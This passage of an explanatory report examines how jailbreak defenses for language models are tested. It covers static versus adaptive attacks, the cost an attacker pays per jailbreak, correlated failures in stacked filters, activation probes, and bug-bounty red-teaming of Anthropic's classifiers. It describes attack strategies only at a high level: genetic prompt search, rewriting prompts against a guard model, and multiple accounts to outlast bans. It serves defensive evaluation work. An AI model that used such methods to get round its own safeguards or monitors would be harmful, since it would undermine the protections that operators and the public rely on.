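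The targets had no outside defenses, and the actions were deliberately harmless, so a model might still have refused dangerous ones. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's other defenses switched on, a version of the swarm broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries, while a public attack tool broke 2. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that training the model shouldn't be the only protection.

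Some teams now run automated adaptive attacks on their own defenses. *RATION* (2026), which controls what AI agents may access, gives the attacker a description of the defense and feedback from every attempt. It tailors the attacks only to its own defense, and acknowledges that the rival defenses it compares might do worse against attacks made for them. *APEX* (2026), which also protects AI agents, avoids this problem by having GPT-5.4 optimize a separate attack for each defense it compares. The same procedure would work for SafeDecoding, SEAT or TrajGuard, since a program can query a defended decoder as easily as a defended agent.

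## Should a defense be judged by its strongest attacker?

Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they attacked, but few people who misuse a chatbot have their skill or patience. A developer might fairly ask whether such attackers set the right standard. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. Attackers can learn or infer how a defense works.
2. A claim that a defense is robust is a claim about the strongest attacker in its stated threat model.
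3. Tests on fixed prompts put no upper limit on what that attacker can achieve.

If all three premises are true, static tests don't support claims of robustness. But each premise faces a serious objection, and some of these objections change what a test should measure.

### Secrecy, query limits and bans

A company that hosts its own model can keep the design of its safeguards private, limit queries and close suspicious accounts. These measures also hinder honest testers. Luo and Han did little testing on the most advanced commercial models, partly because a provider may apply stricter filters to an account that keeps breaking the rules, which makes results vary between runs.

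Secrecy does little to protect SafeDecoding, SEAT or TrajGuard, because their papers are public. Even when a design is private, attackers can learn from how the system reacts. The people who broke circuit breakers in half an hour had only a chat window, and several of them worked out what triggered the defense. Kerckhoffs's principle is sensible here because a company can't know how much an attacker has learned.

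*Position* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) accepts that complicated, private systems of safeguards have clearly protected users. But it adds that secrecy keeps outsiders from testing these systems rigorously or reproducing each other's results, so the protection may be weaker than it looks.

Unlike a secret design, query limits and bans still work when the attacker knows about them. They belong in the threat model, and a tester can apply them. Suppose a service closes an account after 50 blocked attempts, and an attack succeeds once in 250 attempts on average. The attacker then needs about five accounts. How serious an obstacle that is depends on what an account costs and how easily the service can link the five.

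### When the aim is only to raise the cost

Some defenses are meant only to stop casual misuse or to make attacks require more resources, which is a legitimate aim. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons to test a defense. One is that somebody will attack the system, and the likely harm and the attacker's methods then depend on where it is used. Another is scientific, because robustness measures a kind of progress in machine learning that ordinary accuracy misses. *Position* likewise asks researchers to state whether they are studying a practical security problem or trying to advance the science.

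A team that claims only that its defense makes attacks more expensive should measure the increase. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the first success costs *c*/*p* on average. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, MELON cut the success rate of submissions against one model from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. By this formula, the average number of attempts needed for a success rises from 9 to 250. An operator might gladly pay for a defense that makes attacks 28 times as expensive, even though a determined attacker still gets through.

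The formula assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures, so it probably overstates the cost for skilled ones. It also ignores the sharing of jailbreaks. If finding a jailbreak takes $9,000 of expert time and 300 people copy it, the cost is $30 per person. This is why companies worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. The cost of finding one protects a service only until somebody publishes it. After that, the operator has to block it quickly.

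Some testers already report the effort or money an attack takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of request. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, but every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. An ASR of 100 percent for both models would not have shown this improvement.

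In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that jailbreaking either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, while the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the tests. An operator can compare a recent price like this with what an attacker might be willing to spend. Hours of effort are harder to interpret because they depend on the attacker's skill. The institute's specialists took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but a beginner might never manage it.

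Static tests are appropriate evidence for the limited claim that a defense stops people who copy existing jailbreaks. An operator can check this by replaying prompts currently in circulation and repeating the test as new ones appear. To show that a defense makes new attacks harder, testers have to look for the easiest attack that works, which requires taking the defense into account.

### Can static tests rank defenses?

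Static tests can expose a weak defense, but they can't show how much the strongest attacker could achieve. The evidence is less encouraging on whether they can also show which of two defenses is better.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested safeguards on Vicuna with 100 harmful requests and three attacks. One attack added the same string to every request. The other two were adaptive, meaning they took account of the safeguard. One of these used a genetic search to combine fluent sentences, and the other used a language model to rewrite the request based on the target's replies.

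| Safeguard | ASR, fixed string | ASR, genetic search | ASR, rewriting by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| Voting over altered copies, as in SmoothLLM | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model (a separate safety classifier) | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The text filter and the guard model tie for first place against the fixed string. The filter is nearly useless against the genetic search, while the guard model still stops almost everything. A static test alone would not have shown this difference.

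The last column also shows that an adaptive test can mislead. Anyone who had run only the genetic search would have greatly overestimated the guard model. The rewriting attack got past it about six times as often, despite examining only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. The rewriting attack succeeded only a little more often with no safeguard. This last comparison is slightly unfair to the guard model, because the attacks on each safeguard started from prompts found against the undefended model and then searched further.

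### The expense and fairness of adaptive tests

Adaptive tests take skill and time, and they are hard to standardize. *Position* explains why these problems are worse for language models than for image classifiers. Automated searches over text are inefficient, so the best attacks often come from human experts, whose work is slow and difficult to repeat. Researchers also can't write down a formula for a successful attack, so they usually optimize for a stand-in, such as a reply that begins by agreeing. A better score on the stand-in doesn't guarantee a more harmful answer.

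Luo and Han note that if testers choose different attacks for each defense, critics can accuse them of unfairly picking the ones that make a rival defense look bad. Running every attack against every defense would take too many resources. They therefore chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models and used the same five on every defense. They acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defense.

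For a fairer test, testers can fix the requests and the attacker's access and budget, then let the attacker adapt its prompts to each defense within those limits, much as *APEX* did for AI agents. Results won't be exactly repeatable, but testers can run the test several times and report the spread.

An adaptive test doesn't have to be large to be useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed's 24 prompts per request exposed a weakness that a search 30 times as large had missed. A small team that lacks the resources for a thorough test can still publish its defense, as long as it describes the results as performance on known attacks and doesn't call the defense robust.

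*Position* also recommends working on smaller, precisely defined problems. For instance, researchers could allow only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length or make limited changes to a sentence. This would bring back something like the pixel budget, so teams could compare defenses exactly. Attackers would ignore the limit, but a defense that fails the restricted test is unlikely to withstand unrestricted attacks.

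### When an informed attack fails

An attack, even an adaptive one, may fail only because the attacker was weak. This objection is the hardest to answer because no finite set of attacks can establish an upper limit on how well a better attacker would do. Only a proof can, and existing proofs don't cover jailbreaks in ordinary language.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results on a second model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, show how a weak attack can mislead. Their genetic search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests against the undefended model, but on 50 percent when it searched against SmoothLLM-style voting. Most of that difference came from better prompts rather than from the voting making the model less safe. When the researchers replayed one set of prompts from the second search on the undefended model, 42 of 100 worked. The first search had therefore made the undefended model look far safer than it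 was.

Another safeguard, a probe that classified the model's activations, blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts on Llama 2. Without the probe, the attack had succeeded on only 1 of those 48 requests, so nearly all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked a stack of seven safeguards on this model 300 times without success. They report that they found no successful attack within their budget, which is more accurate than reporting an ASR of zero. Such a result is more convincing if the same attack works well with the defense switched off, and if people with different methods and a strong reason to succeed have also failed. It is never a guarantee, but unlike a low ASR on old prompts, it provides some evidence of how the defense performs against the attackers it was built to stop.

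### Two filters that each miss 10 percent

In practice, companies combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose each of two filters misses 10 percent of harmful prompts. If their misses are independent, only 1 percent of prompts get past both. If they miss exactly the same prompts, 10 percent get through and the second filter adds nothing. In general, the share that gets past both is

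*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. Here this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5 percent.

If a filter misses 10 percent of attack prompts, an attacker who tries prompts at random needs about 10 attempts to get one through. An independent second filter with the same miss rate cuts the share that gets through to 1 percent, so the attacker needs about 100 attempts. An informed attacker needs fewer, because they can search for prompts that both filters miss and reuse any they find.

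Alotaibi and Ahmed tested how much layers help against such an attacker by running the genetic search against several combinations on Vicuna. They compared the results with a prediction from attacking each layer separately, which counted a request as broken only if the attacks on all the layers had succeeded.

| Combination | Best single layer | Predicted ASR | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters for unusual text | 72% | 65% | 72% |
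| Two activation probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |

Neither pair did better than its stronger member alone. The six layers together did better than the strongest single layer, but by less than the separate tests predicted. With the guard model included, the other six layers made no measurable difference to this attack's success rate.

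Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers, but luck in the attack's search probably explains much of it. Two runs of their attack on the undefended model each broke about 74 percent of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between which requests they broke. By the formula above, both runs would succeed on about 67 percent of requests, so two filters that never blocked anything would seem to lower the ASR by seven points. That is close to the gaps for the pairs in the table. Whatever the cause, combining the results of separate tests makes a stack look safer than it is.

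The researchers expected safeguards around the same model to share weaknesses, but they couldn't show that any two did. Excluding the guard model, the average correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 between two attacks on the model without a safeguard. Most of the overlap arose because some requests were easy to get answered whatever the safeguard.

Layers also add false refusals. Vicuna alone refused 8 percent of a set of harmless requests, and all seven layers together refused 83 percent, which is too many for a public service. Of every 100 harmless requests, the stack refused 23 that no layer had refused by itself. Two of the layers change the prompt or the way the answer is produced, so they can affect each other in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

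Luo and Han's CASCADE study, from September 2026, found much better combinations. The strongest used two guards on the prompt, a safety reminder and three guards on the answer. It reduced the ASR of five attacks by 97 percent on average, but lowered response quality by about 9 percent and added a delay of about two seconds. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the reductions were 100 and 96 percent. False refusals on XSTest's harmless questions rose from zero to about 8 percent.

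A lighter combination of two guards that check the prompt, PromptGuard and WildGuard, reduced the attack success rate by 87 percent. Alone, PromptGuard reduced it by 54 percent and WildGuard by 80 percent. If the guards missed attacks independently, about 9 percent of the successful attacks would have remained, but 13 percent did. They seem to miss the same attacks somewhat more often than chance would predict, though this is only a rough check because the figures are averaged over several attacks.

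These are good results for an operator worried about known attacks, and the attacks were allowed up to 80 queries per request. But Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models and didn't adapt them to the combinations. All the recommended combinations depend heavily on guard models, the kind of safeguard whose ASR rose from 3 to 19 percent when Alotaibi and Ahmed changed the attack. Researchers should now test the CASCADE combinations against attacks designed to defeat them.

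### How developers test the safeguards they deploy

Some companies pay people to attack their safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers, trained on artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content, that screen both requests and answers. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. However, this prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

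An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 percent. It increased refusals of real users' harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days. Four people or teams did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

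Anthropic couldn't have learned from the 4.4 percent figure whether a universal jailbreak existed or how long people would need to find one. It learned both from the demonstration, which took about 3,700 hours of combined effort. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants could see at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the system. But a real attacker has more than a week and no reason to report the jailbreak.

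Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Testing before release gives a company time to fix any jailbreaks testers find.

The second version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers reads the model's activations in every conversation with a probe that takes little computation, and calls a stronger classifier only if the probe flags something. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests and added about 1 percent to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) counts an attack as successful only if it gets answers to all eight target questions in as much detail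 as an undefended model would give, and no attack did. Less complete answers could still have been useful. However, some earlier jailbreaks had also made the model perform much worse, lowering its score on a test of advanced science from 74 percent to as little as 32 percent.

Layering defenses usually reduces misses, but this arrangement increases them because an answer is blocked only if the probe and the stronger classifier both flag it. If each independently missed 10 percent of harmful answers, together they would miss 19 percent. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive, and it can be, because a false alarm leads only to a second check. TrajGuard works in much the same way.

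Anthropic considers its probes harder to fool than a model's final output. But in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, the best probe blocked 89 percent of plain harmful requests and none of the prompts optimized against it. Both may be correct, because the attackers in those tests could check every candidate prompt against the probe, and Anthropic's customers can't. Testing Anthropic's probes against attackers who can see the scores would show how much of the protection depends on hiding them.

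Governments also test these systems. The AI Security Institute reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, in its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks. Its testers share their findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Even if human testers fail to break a defense in thousands of hours, that result can therefore become outdated quickly.

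Companies also have to decide what result is good enough. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he said were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Current models stayed available, and the pause was separate from a delay in training the next model (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

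Amodei's explanation gives no figure for the standard, so outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell. But it makes sense for the standard to rise with the model's abilities. Having to spend $10,000 to find a jailbreak may be an adequate obstacle if the model can offer only textbook information, but far too small a one if it can help someone carry out a serious attack.
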